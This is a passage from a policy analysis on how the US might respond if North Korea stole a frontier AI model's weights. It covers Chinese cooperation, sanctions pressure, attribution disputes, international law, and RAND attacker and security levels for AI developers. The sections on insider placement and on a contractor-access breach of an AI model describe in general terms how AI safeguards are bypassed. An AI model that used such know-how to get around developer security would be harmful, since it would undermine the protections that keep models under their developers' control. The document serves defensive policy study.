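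The standard example is Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, a Chinese territory with its own financial regulators. In September 2005 the US Treasury named it as a money-laundering concern because of its North Korean customers. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the Macau authorities froze about $25 million in accounts linked to North Korea. Other banks in the region began to drop North Korean business without waiting for an American order. In 2007 the US agreed to return the money as part of a nuclear deal and planned to send it through the Bank of China. The Bank of China refused to take it because it feared for its own standing, even though the US and Chinese governments both wanted the deal.

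Juan Zarate, a former Treasury and White House official, concludes in *Treasury's War* (2013) that financial pressure can get Chinese institutions to act even against Beijing's stated policy. In *Getting Tough on North Korea* (2017), Joshua Stanton, Sung-Yoon Lee and Bruce Klingner called for more of it, urging Washington to penalise Chinese banks and companies that help Pyongyang move money. The 2016 American case against the trading company Dandong Hongxiang is another common example of such pressure.

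China has also put other interests ahead of its ally even when its banks were not under threat. In 1992 it angered North Korea by recognising South Korea for the sake of trade, according to Beijing Bulletin's *Xi Jinping gives tacit approval to Pyongyang's posture*. Minseon Ku, a diplomacy scholar at DePaul University, told AFP that China wants stability above all and is busy managing its differences with the United States. If so, Beijing might give up some North Korean hackers to protect a trade truce, just as it acted on fentanyl in return for lower tariffs.

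But North Korea can also offer China something. Yang sees an implicit exchange in the June summit, in which Kim repeated his support for China's claim to Taiwan and Xi kept quiet about nuclear weapons. If China's help depends on what it gets in return, Washington has to offer more than Pyongyang does. It could, for example, offer China a say in any American talks with Kim. Town and colleagues think China is rebuilding the alliance partly in case such talks resume, so it would probably value being consulted.

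Threats against banks work better against the theft of money than the theft of model weights. Thieves with $2 billion in cryptocurrency need someone to turn it into usable currency, and the payments pass through people who fear losing their bank accounts. Someone who copies a model may never send a payment that a bank could block. Washington could still threaten Chinese banks to make the Chinese government act, but that is a much larger confrontation than asking a bank to drop a few customers. The United States has so far penalised small banks and avoided China's largest, whose collapse would also hurt American trade. China has prepared for such threats with a 2021 law that lets Chinese citizens and companies sue those who carry out foreign sanctions against them.

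### Developers protect the weights themselves

If China's help is uncertain or expensive, the obvious alternative is to stop the theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the study from RAND (2024), is the usual starting point. It leaves planning for the aftermath of a theft outside its scope and concentrates on what developers can do beforehand. It sorts attacks into five levels of "operational capacity", which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce with these approximate resources for a single operation:

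| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider with fewer resources but more access | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
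| OC5 | One of the most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these attackers. A developer at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attack but should not count on stopping an OC4 attack.

The lower levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates and strong authentication. At SL3 the developer also defends against its own staff. It limits who can access the weights, makes them work through software that hinders copying, and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. SL4 moves important protections into hardware, including a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At SL5, weights that are not being used to serve customers are kept on a network with no outside connection. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected developers to need help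 from national security agencies to reach it.

RAND's study mentions North Korea but does not assign it an OC level. It repeats an allegation that the country spends about $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, a figure that comes from a defector's 2015 BBC interview. The Binance theft, which involved months of preparation and fake recruitment, is better evidence of the country's capability. The theft was at least an OC3 operation, and the state could assign many more people to a high-priority target. The state also shields its hackers from foreign courts, which is one of the advantages RAND lists for OC4.

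A deliberate North Korean attempt to steal a frontier model would therefore plausibly fall at OC4, or between OC3 and OC4. No public evidence puts North Korea at OC5. After the Binance theft it could perhaps find $1 billion, but an OC5 attacker also has skills years ahead of public knowledge and access that took decades to build. North Korea's IT workers complicate the ranking, because getting a job at the target takes few resources. RAND includes "candidate placement" in its list of attack methods, and most of the experts it consulted agreed that insiders were a serious danger.

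Available estimates put developers at or below the level they would need. Lisa Thiergart, a security researcher, estimated in her undated talk *Security* that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, with a few starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from 2026, puts them at roughly SL3. Both are outsiders' judgements. The controls Anthropic announced in May 2025 were meant to stop most attackers, but its safety policy excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, for example through insiders or new combinations of attacks. North Korea might well mount such a programme.

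A breach in April 2026 illustrated the remaining gaps. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Using the model falls far short of copying its weights, but the weak point was an outside supplier, as it had been at Bybit. Recorded Future, a security firm that sells protection against such threats, argues in *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI* that North Korea is the most motivated of the states seeking advanced AI, because it can turn access directly into revenue. The firm wants developers to vet the individual people who get early access instead of relying on contractual promises from their employers.

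Better security has to work against many attempts. RAND's experts scored the chance that a single operation would succeed, but according to the report, the combined chance rises with repeated attempts. Binance says it stopped 57 North Korean attempts in 2026 and failed to stop one. If each of 58 independent attempts had a 2 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁸, or about 69 per cent.

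The experts also disagreed about how much protection the higher levels would give. Some thought SL3 was enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 attacker. The drawbacks are easier to predict. Tighter controls slow down research, and companies in a race have reasons to put them off. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in May 2026, so the industry was still writing down what the top level requires. A developer worried mainly about North Korea may not need to wait for the standard, because reaching SL4 would make a North Korean theft much less likely, even if Chinese or American spies could still get in.

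These are not reasons to avoid talking to China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, supports the AI dialogue even if China promises nothing, because it shows Washington what China is doing and where it is vulnerable. Chinese officials who read her remarks may be less keen to discuss a security failure of their own.

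### The week after a theft

Suppose the FBI publicly blames North Korea for stealing a frontier model's weights, gives Beijing solid technical evidence, and asks China to find the thieves' servers and arrest any operators on Chinese soil. The three views lead to different expectations for the next seven days.

| View | What Beijing would do | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| China protects its ally | Question the evidence or keep quiet, and arrest nobody. It might privately tell Pyongyang to be more careful. | Chinese police detain operators or cut their connections, and Washington gives nothing in return. |
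| China acts for a price | Avoid committing itself until Washington makes a credible threat or offer, then take limited steps, probably without publicity. | China refuses despite a serious threat or a generous offer, or helps at once for free. |
| Developers must protect themselves | Anything from refusal to a sincere search, but too late to stop the thieves from copying the file. | Chinese police reach the thieves' machines before the file has spread. |

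A week of Chinese silence or a secret warning to Pyongyang would be consistent with all three reasons. Telling protection from bargaining requires comparing cases in which Washington pressed China hard with cases in which it barely tried. If China behaves the same way in both, it is probably protecting its ally.

The Binance theft is a poor test of US–China cooperation because Trump was not yet asking for China's help, so China had little reason to give up anything. South Korea's foreign ministry said within days that it was working closely with the United States on North Korean hacking, but Trump told reporters "I'm not concerned", according to Boston 25 News.

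## What Beijing and Moscow say about accusations against North Korea

On 2 November 2026, two days after the FBI's accusation, a reporter from the South Korean news agency Yonhap asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the Binance theft and a North Korean missile test. Spokeswoman Mao Ning's only comment on the theft was "we are not aware of the situation", according to The Paper, a Shanghai news site. She said China had noted the reports of the test and North Korea's repeated statements about American, South Korean and Japanese military activity.

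The ministry almost certainly knew about the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, so Mao was declining to comment. Chinese diplomats have a fuller position on such accusations, parts of which they have used since at least 2014.

### The official position

China mainly argues that attribution, a public finding about who carried out a cyber operation, is difficult and often political. Geng Shuang, then a ministry spokesman, gave the standard version of this argument in September 2019, after reports that hackers had targeted Tibetans. He said that sources were hard to trace because cyberspace was "highly virtual", and that accusers should provide sufficient evidence instead of "groundless speculations" (Reuters' *China says it resolutely opposes cyber attacks, accused of targeting Tibetans* (2019)).

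China and Russia also want the United Nations to set the rules. They and several partners sent the General Assembly a draft code of conduct for information security in 2011 and a revised one in 2015. Later in 2015, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed in a UN report that accusations that a state committed wrongful cyber acts "should be substantiated". They didn't settle how much evidence is enough or who should see it. American and British government lawyers have since argued that international law does not oblige a state to publish its evidence.

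China adds that it is a victim of hacking, above all by the United States. In 2020, after Washington charged four Chinese soldiers with breaking into the credit-reporting agency Equifax, Geng said that China's government and military never steal trade secrets online. He accused American agencies of "large-scale, organized and indiscriminate" cyber theft and surveillance, as CGTN's *China says it never engages in cyber theft after U.S. charge* (2020) reports. Another spokesman, Lin Jian, called the United States the world's "No.1 'hacking empire'" in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Indictment on 12 Chinese Nationals* (2025). Both men were responding to charges against Chinese citizens, and the ministry is usually calmer and says less when the accused is North Korea.

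### From Sony to Binance

China's fullest response came after the Sony breach. The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December 2014, and two days later the US secretary of state, John Kerry, called his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi. Wang told him that China opposed any country or individual using facilities in another country to attack a third, according to China Daily's *China against all forms of cyber attacks, cyberterrorism* (2014). That principle would apply to North Koreans who hacked American companies from China, but Wang did not say whether any had.

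Hua Chunying, the ministry's spokeswoman, repeated the principle the next day and offered "constructive cooperation" on cybersecurity based on mutual respect and trust (Business Standard's *China opposes cyber attacks*). On 23 December she dismissed reports that China had helped the hackers and said the United States and North Korea should talk to each other (China Daily's *China calls hacking allegations irresponsible* (2014)). A day later she called for evidence, saying that cyberattacks tend to be anonymous and cross borders, so "we must have full, professional and complete facts before making any conclusions" (China Daily's *China urges restraint over alleged Sony hacking* (2014)). When Washington imposed sanctions in January, she asked the "relevant parties" to act with caution (Reuters' *China urges "relevant parties" to avoid tension on Korean peninsula* (2015)).

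Russia took North Korea's side more openly. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Alexander Lukashevich, said on 25 December 2014 that the United States had offered no proof and that North Korean anger at Sony's film was "quite understandable". He also praised North Korea's offer of a joint investigation, which the United States had turned down.

Russia and China both blamed the United States for WannaCry before Washington had accused anyone. The malware spread in May 2017 using a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Vladimir Putin, who was in Beijing at the time, said that American intelligence services were the virus's original source. An editorial in the state-run China Daily said there were "no clues" to who was behind the malware and accused Washington of hypocrisy, according to The China Project's *China points finger at America, not North Korea, for cyber attacks*. The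 tool did come from the NSA, but that doesn't show who used it. There is no known Chinese foreign ministry reply to Washington's formal attribution of the attack to North Korea in December 2017, or to the criminal charges that followed in September 2018.

The ministry's transcripts also don't mention the Bybit theft, which the FBI blamed on North Korea on 26 February 2025. Neither *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on February 27, 2025* nor the transcript for 28 February contains a question about it, although foreign reporters asked about tariffs, fentanyl and deported Uyghurs. The simplest explanation is that nobody asked, though the ministry sometimes leaves questions out of its transcripts. It is unclear what Moscow said about Bybit, or how either government responded to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's October 2025 report on North Korean cyber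 activity. Neither China nor Russia belongs to the team.

After the Binance theft, most of the public response from both countries came from state media. Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026) gives Kim Yo Jong's denial at length, describes the thieves as a group "allegedly 'supported'" by North Korea, and does not mention the FBI. *Пхеньян ответил на слова США о связях взломавших Binance хакеров с КНДР* (2026), from the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, likewise leads with Kim's charge of provocation. Sputnik's *Pyongyang Calls Binance Incident Continuation of US Hostile Policy Against North Korea* (2026) adds, in its own words, that the FBI had made its claim "without providing evidence". The privately owned Russian daily Kommersant, however, reported the FBI's accusation and Trump's doubts alongside the denial in *Власти КНДР назвали провокацией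 обвинения в причастности к взлому Binance*. The Russian government itself has made no known statement on the theft.

Kim also made a counter-accusation, according to UNIAN's *Хто винен у викраденні $6,3 мільярда з Binance*. She noted that Washington had announced plans to confiscate stolen cryptocurrency for a strategic reserve, and said that whoever ended up with the coins might be a "hint" to who was behind the hack. Having the coins would be weak evidence of guilt, because police routinely seize stolen property.

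China and Russia have mostly left it to North Korea to deny that it was responsible. China's foreign ministry has denied only China's own involvement. When asked about North Korea, it called for evidence in the Sony case and declined to comment in the Binance case. The counter-accusations over WannaCry came from Chinese state media and from Putin. Neither government is known to have publicly accepted, or acted on, an American finding that North Korea carried out a particular hack.

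Beijing and Moscow came closest to accepting the accusations through the United Nations. Chinese and Russian experts sat on its former sanctions panel, whose last major report, in March 2024, covered 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies, worth about $3 billion. But the experts did not speak for their governments, and Russia vetoed the panel's renewal the same month.

### How much evidence the accusers published

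China had a reasonable case for waiting for more evidence in December 2014. The FBI's first statement on Sony was short and withheld some of the evidence to protect its sources. Several American security researchers also doubted it. Wilson (2015), in *China’s Position on the Sony Attack*, a staff paper for a US congressional commission, notes that the attackers had routed their traffic through servers in Bolivia, Italy, the United States and five other countries, so a server's location was weak evidence of who was using it. On 7 January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, gave more detail, including "clear links" to the malware in a 2013 attack on South Korea.

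The public case on WannaCry was also thin at first. Tom Bossert, Trump's homeland security adviser, said that the finding rested on evidence and that other governments and companies, including Britain and Microsoft, had confirmed it (DW's *US and UK blame North Korea for WannaCry cyberattack*, 2017). The Washington Times (2017) quotes an official explanation that relied partly on "tradecraft", the hackers' habitual methods. North Korea complained that the Americans had no "forensic evidence" (Ratopati's *DPRK rejects U.S. accusation of being responsible for WannaCry cyber attack*). Governments can have political reasons for accepting an attribution as well as for rejecting one. Japan endorsed the accusation within a day, in a statement that refers to "maximizing pressure on North Korea" (the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *The U.S. Statement on North Korea’s Cyberattacks*, 2017).

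The US Justice Department released much more evidence in September 2018, when it charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin-hyok, over the Sony hack, WannaCry and the theft from Bangladesh's central bank. The 172-page complaint set out the hackers' infrastructure, shell companies, email accounts and aliases (Segal 2018, *Cyber Week in Review*). Park never stood trial, so no court tested the evidence. But it was the kind of detailed case that China had asked for in 2014, and Beijing is not known to have responded to it.

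China's behaviour in 2010 also suggests that a lack of evidence is not the main obstacle. Wilson points out that China refused to blame North Korea for sinking a South Korean warship and for shelling a South Korean island that year. North Korea denied the sinking but admitted the shelling, claiming that the South had fired first. China therefore avoided assigning blame even in a case where there was no doubt about who had fired on the island.

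Sputnik's complaint about the Binance case is partly right. The FBI said the thieves had converted most of the stolen coins into Ethereum, a major cryptocurrency, but the wallet addresses it listed do not alone show who controls them. Investigators work that out by comparing the theft with earlier ones, examining the malware and servers, and sometimes using secret intelligence.

Hackers can also plant false clues about who carried out an attack. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the organisers' computers. Parts of it resembled the Lazarus Group's code, and some analysts suspected North Korea. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, then showed that someone had forged the resemblance, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. The case is the best public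 argument for patience before blaming North Korea, but Moscow is unlikely to use it because the charges implicate Russia.

Outsiders would probably have less evidence to check after a theft of model weights than they had after the Binance theft. The developer's server logs and the attackers' malware might point to North Korea, but no public ledger would show where the weights went. The developer might not want to publish the logs, since they would reveal how its defences had failed, and intelligence agencies would not want to explain how they monitor North Korean networks. China could ask for complete facts, knowing that Washington was unlikely to publish them.

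### China's accusations against the United States

When Chinese agencies accuse the United States of hacking, they rely on much the same kind of evidence that China finds insufficient from Washington. In September 2022, China's national virus-response centre and the security company Qihoo 360 said that the NSA had broken into Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. They cited attack tools that matched ones leaked from the NSA, and activity that fitted American working hours and stopped on American holidays. These clues are serious, and Western firms use similar ones, but they are circumstantial. Anyone could use the tools after the leak, as WannaCry's creators did, and hackers can choose their hours to mislead investigators.

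In April 2025, police in Harbin, China, named three people as American agents and accused them of cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games. The foreign ministry condemned the US government the same day, according to China Youth Daily's *China urges U.S. to stop any attack including cyberattack* (2025). The police also accused two American universities of taking part, without explaining how. The ministry could not have endorsed that accusation so quickly if it had applied Hua's standard of having full and complete facts before drawing any conclusion.

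American practice is also inconsistent. The 2018 complaint is far more detailed than most Chinese accusations, but a typical FBI announcement is only a page or two long, and readers have to take the agency's word for it. Both governments accept circumstantial evidence against their rivals and ask for more when the accused is a friend. It is still worth giving China the evidence it requests, because a detailed case can persuade other governments and makes a refusal harder to defend. But judging by China's record, better evidence alone would probably not lead it to blame North Korea publicly.

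### What China might do in private

A government that stays silent in public could still be pressing its ally in private. It may prefer a quiet warning, which doesn't embarrass the ally or give Washington a victory to announce. Mao's answer on Binance was consistent with this, because she neither defended North Korea nor called the FBI's claim groundless. Xi and Trump were due to meet on 19 November, so she also had a reason to avoid a quarrel with either side.

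Washington has directly asked for such pressure at least once. Wilson writes that after the Sony breach the Americans reportedly asked Beijing for a "blocking action" to stop further North Korean attacks, since nearly all of the North's telecommunications ran through state-owned China Unicom. China did not reply publicly. North Korea's internet connection then failed repeatedly over several days from 22 December, the day after Kerry's call to Wang. There is no public evidence that China cut the connection, though the timing might suggest it. Wilson also found no evidence of an American attack, which some people suspected.

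Wilson thought China was unlikely to help, partly because it had suspended a joint working group on cyber issues seven months earlier, after the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking. Wilson also noted that China was censoring domestic reports of the Sony attack, which would be odd if it were preparing to condemn North Korea. By November 2026 the United States and China were talking again, including about AI, but China's public response on Binance was much shorter than its responses on Sony.

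A case from 2015 shows that China will sometimes act on American evidence without announcing it. American officials told reporters that October that China had arrested a handful of hackers shortly before Xi's state visit, working from a list Washington had supplied. The United States had been threatening sanctions over commercial hacking, so the arrests fit the view that China acts when it has something to gain. But the hackers were in China and were not working for a government allied with it. There is no comparable public account of China detaining North Korean hackers at America's request.

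Trump has said that he would raise the Binance theft with North Korea himself if it proved responsible, which is what Hua recommended to Washington in 2014. If American officials approached Beijing privately instead of accusing North Korea in public, China could act without admitting that its ally was guilty. They could also share evidence that they would never publish, but after a theft of model weights, this would mean telling a rival's government how they had tracked the hackers.

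## Does North Korea count as a rogue actor?

A private request to Beijing would carry more weight if American officials could point to something China had already promised. The protocol against "non-state actors" that Bessent announced in May is the nearest thing so far. In weapons law, "non-state actor" has a fairly settled meaning that excludes the North Korean government and anyone working for it. AI researchers often use "rogue actor" instead, which has no agreed meaning.

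The omission may be accidental, since Bessent spoke amid alarm over what criminals and terrorists might do with Anthropic's Mythos model. But a government reluctant to act against an ally could still cite his wording as a reason not to.

### The definition in Resolution 1540

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540*, which ordered all countries to help keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. A footnote defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities the resolution covers.

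Whether someone is a non-state actor depends on whose authority they act under. A hacker in the Reconnaissance General Bureau who steals on orders is acting for North Korea, so he is not a non-state actor, even if he steals money as a gangster would. This holds even if the theft itself is unlawful, because "lawful authority" most naturally means authority that the state's own law confers, and the bureau belongs to North Korea's armed forces. If breaking international law made an official a non-state actor, the footnote would no longer separate states from anyone else.

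The drafting history of Security Council Resolution 1540 helps to explain its wording. In February 2004 President George W. Bush gave a speech on weapons proliferation that discussed Iraq, Iran and North Korea before turning to the black market run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, whose exposure prompted the resolution. The resolution the Council adopted two months later names none of these countries. Datan (2005) writes in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that it "circumvents the question of state responsibility" by concentrating on non-state actors.

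That was probably necessary to reach agreement. Some governments feared that the resolution would legitimise the weapons that certain states already had. The drafters dropped the phrase "illicit acquisition", which might have implied that some acquisition was allowed. Early drafts called on countries to "interdict" suspicious shipments if necessary. According to Datan, China was the last of the five permanent members to agree, and did so only after that word was removed. A text aimed at North Korea, China's neighbour, would presumably have been even harder to negotiate.

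The narrow definition leaves less of a gap in nuclear matters because other treaties deal with states, and Resolution 1540 leaves their obligations unchanged. Two years after adopting it, the Security Council separately sanctioned North Korea by name for its nuclear test. No comparable treaty limits which states may hold a powerful AI model. If Washington and Beijing borrow the term "non-state actor" without the treaties and sanctions that accompany it, no rule will cover North Korea.

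Resolution 1540 hardly applies to AI. Its definition of "related materials" includes technology on national control lists that could be used to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government could argue that this covers a model capable of designing a pathogen, but no government is known to have done so.

The resolution has other parts that an AI agreement could copy. Its first paragraph forbids states from supporting non-state actors that are trying to get the weapons. Its third requires border, export and financial controls against proliferation in general, including controls on brokering. An AI agreement with similar rules would forbid North Korea from selling a stolen model to a gang and would require China to control brokers on its territory, but North Korea could still keep a copy for itself.

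### Between terrorists and great powers

Terrorists usually have no state to protect them. Some groups have foreign sponsors, but few governments would defend a group that attacked both American and Chinese cities. Police could arrest its members wherever they turned up, which matters because threats of retaliation hardly work on them.

A rival great power is nearly the opposite of a rogue actor. The United States can't arrest Chinese intelligence officers in Beijing, but it can threaten to respond in kind, and both governments have cities, trade and military forces they don't want to lose. They also have things to offer each other.

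North Korea steals as criminal groups do, but with a state's money, schools and patience. It shields its hackers from foreign courts, and its nuclear weapons make a military response to theft very dangerous. It is already under such heavy sanctions that the threat of more has little effect, and China and Russia can veto new ones in the Security Council. American threats have plainly not deterred North Korea from stealing, though they may well deter it from starting a war.

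Bargaining is more realistic with North Korea than with a terrorist group, because Kim Jong Un can give orders and wants things from Washington. But a bargain over stolen weights would be unusually hard to enforce, because even if North Korea handed back a disk or deleted a file while inspectors watched, nobody could prove that it had not kept another copy.

For China, the difference is also practical. Detaining North Korean hackers would be police work, like helping the United States catch terrorists, but the suspects would work for an allied government, so China's leaders would probably make the decision instead of its police. A protocol between technical agencies would do little to settle it.

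### Whose act it is, and whose territory it came from

International law has its own rules for when a state is responsible for someone's actions. The standard text is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily.

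Article 4 treats the acts of a state's organs, such as a ministry, an army unit or a single official, as the state's own. Under Article 7, this holds even when an official exceeds his orders, as long as he is acting in his official capacity. Under Article 8, the conduct of people with no official position counts as the state's if they are acting "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that paying, training and equipping a group was not enough to establish control. The state had to have effective control of the particular operation.

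These articles determine whose act a theft is, but whether it was illegal depends on whether the state broke an obligation. Countries spy on one another all the time, and international law has no clear general ban on spying in peacetime. France holds that unauthorised entry into its computer systems may violate its sovereignty, while Britain has said it sees no specific rule to that effect. Even if a theft of weights were clearly North Korea's act, a lawyer in Beijing could therefore still argue that it was ordinary espionage.

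That uncertainty also affects the rule most often cited against countries that host hackers. According to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), which also called for accusations to be substantiated, states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" committed with information technology. Lawyers call this a due-diligence norm because it concerns the care a state takes over what others do on its soil. The Chinese foreign ministry's coordinator for cyber affairs and a special representative of the Russian president both joined the consensus on the report. North Korea had no expert in the group, but the General Assembly later called on all UN members to be guided by the report.

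The norm is voluntary, and China can also say that it didn't know. American officials can counter that claim by sending Beijing the addresses of the servers involved. A later UN group, which again included Chinese and Russian experts, agreed in 2021 that a state that learns of such activity should take reasonable steps to stop it, though it doesn't have to monitor every network in the country.

Two other passages in the UN General Assembly's 2015 report could help Washington. The report says states should respond to appropriate requests to curb malicious activity from their territory against another country's critical infrastructure, and it encourages governments to say which infrastructure they consider critical. The United States could add the servers that hold frontier models to its list before any theft. The report also accepts that an attack launched from a country's territory may not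 be enough to show that its government was behind it, so China could shut down a server without admitting fault.

### Five ways the weights could travel

How far these rules apply depends on who takes the weights, where they take them from, and who ends up with a copy. The table assumes an American model whose developer has never published the weights.

| Case | Whose act is it? | Is a non-state actor involved? | Does the territory norm apply to China? |
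|---|---|---|---|
| An officer steals the weights from Pyongyang | North Korea's | No | Only if he uses computers or networks in China and China knows |
| A North Korean IT worker living in China copies them | North Korea's, if he acts for a state body or on instructions | Only if he acts on his own | Yes, once China knows, if the copying is a wrongful act by North Korea |
| A Chinese broker sells a copy | The broker's | Yes | Doubtful |
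| North Korea gives a copy to Russia | North Korea's and Russia's, each for its own part | No | Not unless they use Chinese territory |
| A criminal gang buys a copy from North Korea | The gang's purchase, North Korea's sale | The gang is one; North Korea is not | Doubtful, even if the gang is in China |

The officer in Pyongyang is the simplest case of state responsibility and the one where a promise about non-state actors helps least. China might still be able to act, because hackers usually work through computers in other countries. If the officer used a server in Shenyang, Beijing could disconnect it. It is less clear whether a country "allows its territory to be used" when its cables only carry the traffic.

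The IT worker is harder to classify. If the North Korean body he works under told him to copy the weights, the theft is North Korea's. But if he copied them to extort money for himself, without telling his superiors, he might be a non-state actor in that theft. North Korea's general hold over his life would probably not meet the court's test of control, and investigators might struggle to find out what he was told to do. UN sanctions give China a firmer obligation here than the norm does. Since the end of 2019, they have required countries to send home North Koreans earning money abroad, with few exceptions, whether or not they steal anything.

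The promise about non-state actors does have some use against the Chinese broker, because he is a private person selling a dangerous model, even though he got it from a government. The due-diligence norm fits him less well. It covers internationally wrongful acts, meaning breaches of international law by states, and a private sale is not normally one. The 2015 report does say that states should try to prevent the spread of malicious software tools, but a general-purpose model is not obviously such a tool. China's own criminal law would be a better basis for an arrest, since it punishes people who illegally obtain computer data or handle the proceeds of crime.

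If North Korea gave Russia a copy of the AI it stole, no non-state actor would be involved. Russia might share responsibility for the theft if it had knowingly helped, but no existing rule clearly forbids accepting a copy afterwards. Under nuclear law, the states that may have nuclear weapons promise not to hand them over, and the others promise not to receive them. An agreement between the United States and China alone couldn't bind Russia to refuse stolen AI.

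If North Korea sold to a gang, the gang would be the sort of outsider Bessent described, and China and the United States could both pursue it without taking a position on North Korea. A protocol between the two countries would not make the sale a breach by North Korea, but an AI version of Resolution 1540 would if it bound every UN member, as the original does.

North Korea's denials make it harder for China to argue that a promise about non-state actors excludes North Korean hackers. If China accepted a denial like Kim Yo Jong's after a theft of weights, it would be treating the thieves as private criminals, and the promise would apply to them. But Mao Ning's answer on Binance shows how easily a spokeswoman can avoid saying whether hackers work for a state.

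### How proposed AI agreements draw the line

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes deterrence for states and nonproliferation for rogue actors. North Korea could fall into either category. It has territory to lose, so in principle other states can deter it. But China and the United States could also treat it as a rogue actor and try to restrict its access to chips and model weights. That choice is political and doesn't follow from the paper's general argument.

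The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against building AI more capable than humans, has made a much stricter proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-member states or to "entities outside a Party State", whether the buyer was a North Korean ministry or a gang.

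The draft's commentary also uses the terms "rogue actors" and "rogue states" without defining either. North Korea appears in a footnote, as a country that left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons. The draft rejects a similar exception for superintelligence, and Article I requires members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent its development in countries outside the agreement. China would find it hard to reconcile that requirement with protecting North Korea. However, members are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help find dangerous AI work in non-member countries.

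This kind of membership rule covers North Korea well as long as the country stays out. If North Korea joined, it could buy monitored chips with a presumption of approval, and it would have to accept inspections in return. Washington and Beijing would both have to agree to each inspection of a suspected site, so China could protect North Korea by refusing.

The limits also concern training more than possession. Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. They would allow clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a stolen model with a trillion weights at one byte each. Restrictions meant to stop anyone from building a superintelligence therefore might not stop a thief from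 running an existing model.

### Naming the state or naming the conduct

The most direct way to close the gap would be to write "including North Korea" into the protocol. Nobody could then claim that the country was outside it. China has set a precedent by voting for UN sanctions that name North Korea, but those votes followed nuclear tests that the North had announced, and China now avoids even mentioning denuclearisation. It would be unlikely to name its ally over a theft that hasn't happened. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow.

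A list of countries would also go out of date, and it would invite a dispute over who else belongs on it, since China would have its own candidates. North Korea would gain nothing by behaving better unless the agreement included a way for countries to get off the list.

An agreement could instead describe the forbidden act without saying who commits it. Weapons treaties already do this. Scher and colleagues quote several examples for other purposes: the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer them "to any recipient whatsoever", the Chemical Weapons Convention bans transfers "to anyone", and a protocol on blinding lasers bans transfers "to any State or non-State entity". China and Russia have joined all three. Any of these phrases would cover North Korea as a recipient without the embarrassment of naming it.

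A similar AI clause might commit each government to stopping anyone on its territory from stealing, storing, running or selling the unpublished weights of another country's model. It would cover the IT worker, the Chinese broker, a gang working from China and the Pyongyang officer's server in Shenyang. Chinese police could act on the server's address alone, without having to decide who was behind the theft, a question China has avoided for more than a decade. The clause would also suit the present talks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that their most realistic aim is for each country to discuss the risks it sees and what it can do about them within its own system.

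Such a clause would not cover anything North Korea does entirely on its own soil, including giving stolen weights directly to Russia. A ban on receiving stolen weights could cover that transfer, but only if Russia also agreed to the ban.

Read literally, the clause would also bind the Chinese and American intelligence services, each of which would surely like a copy of the other country's best model. China and the United States could exempt themselves, but North Korea would then ask why its officers deserved worse treatment than theirs. The two governments could instead leave the point vague and expect each other to keep spying. The term "non-state actors" avoids that argument, which may be part of its appeal to both governments.

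## What North Korea could do with a stolen model

China would have more reason to stretch a promise about "non-state actors" to cover North Korea's state hackers, or to act without a promise, if it expected a stolen model to do serious damage in China. The damage would depend on how much the model added to what North Korea already has. Its hackers routinely use AI, much of which is free.

### The AI that North Korea already uses

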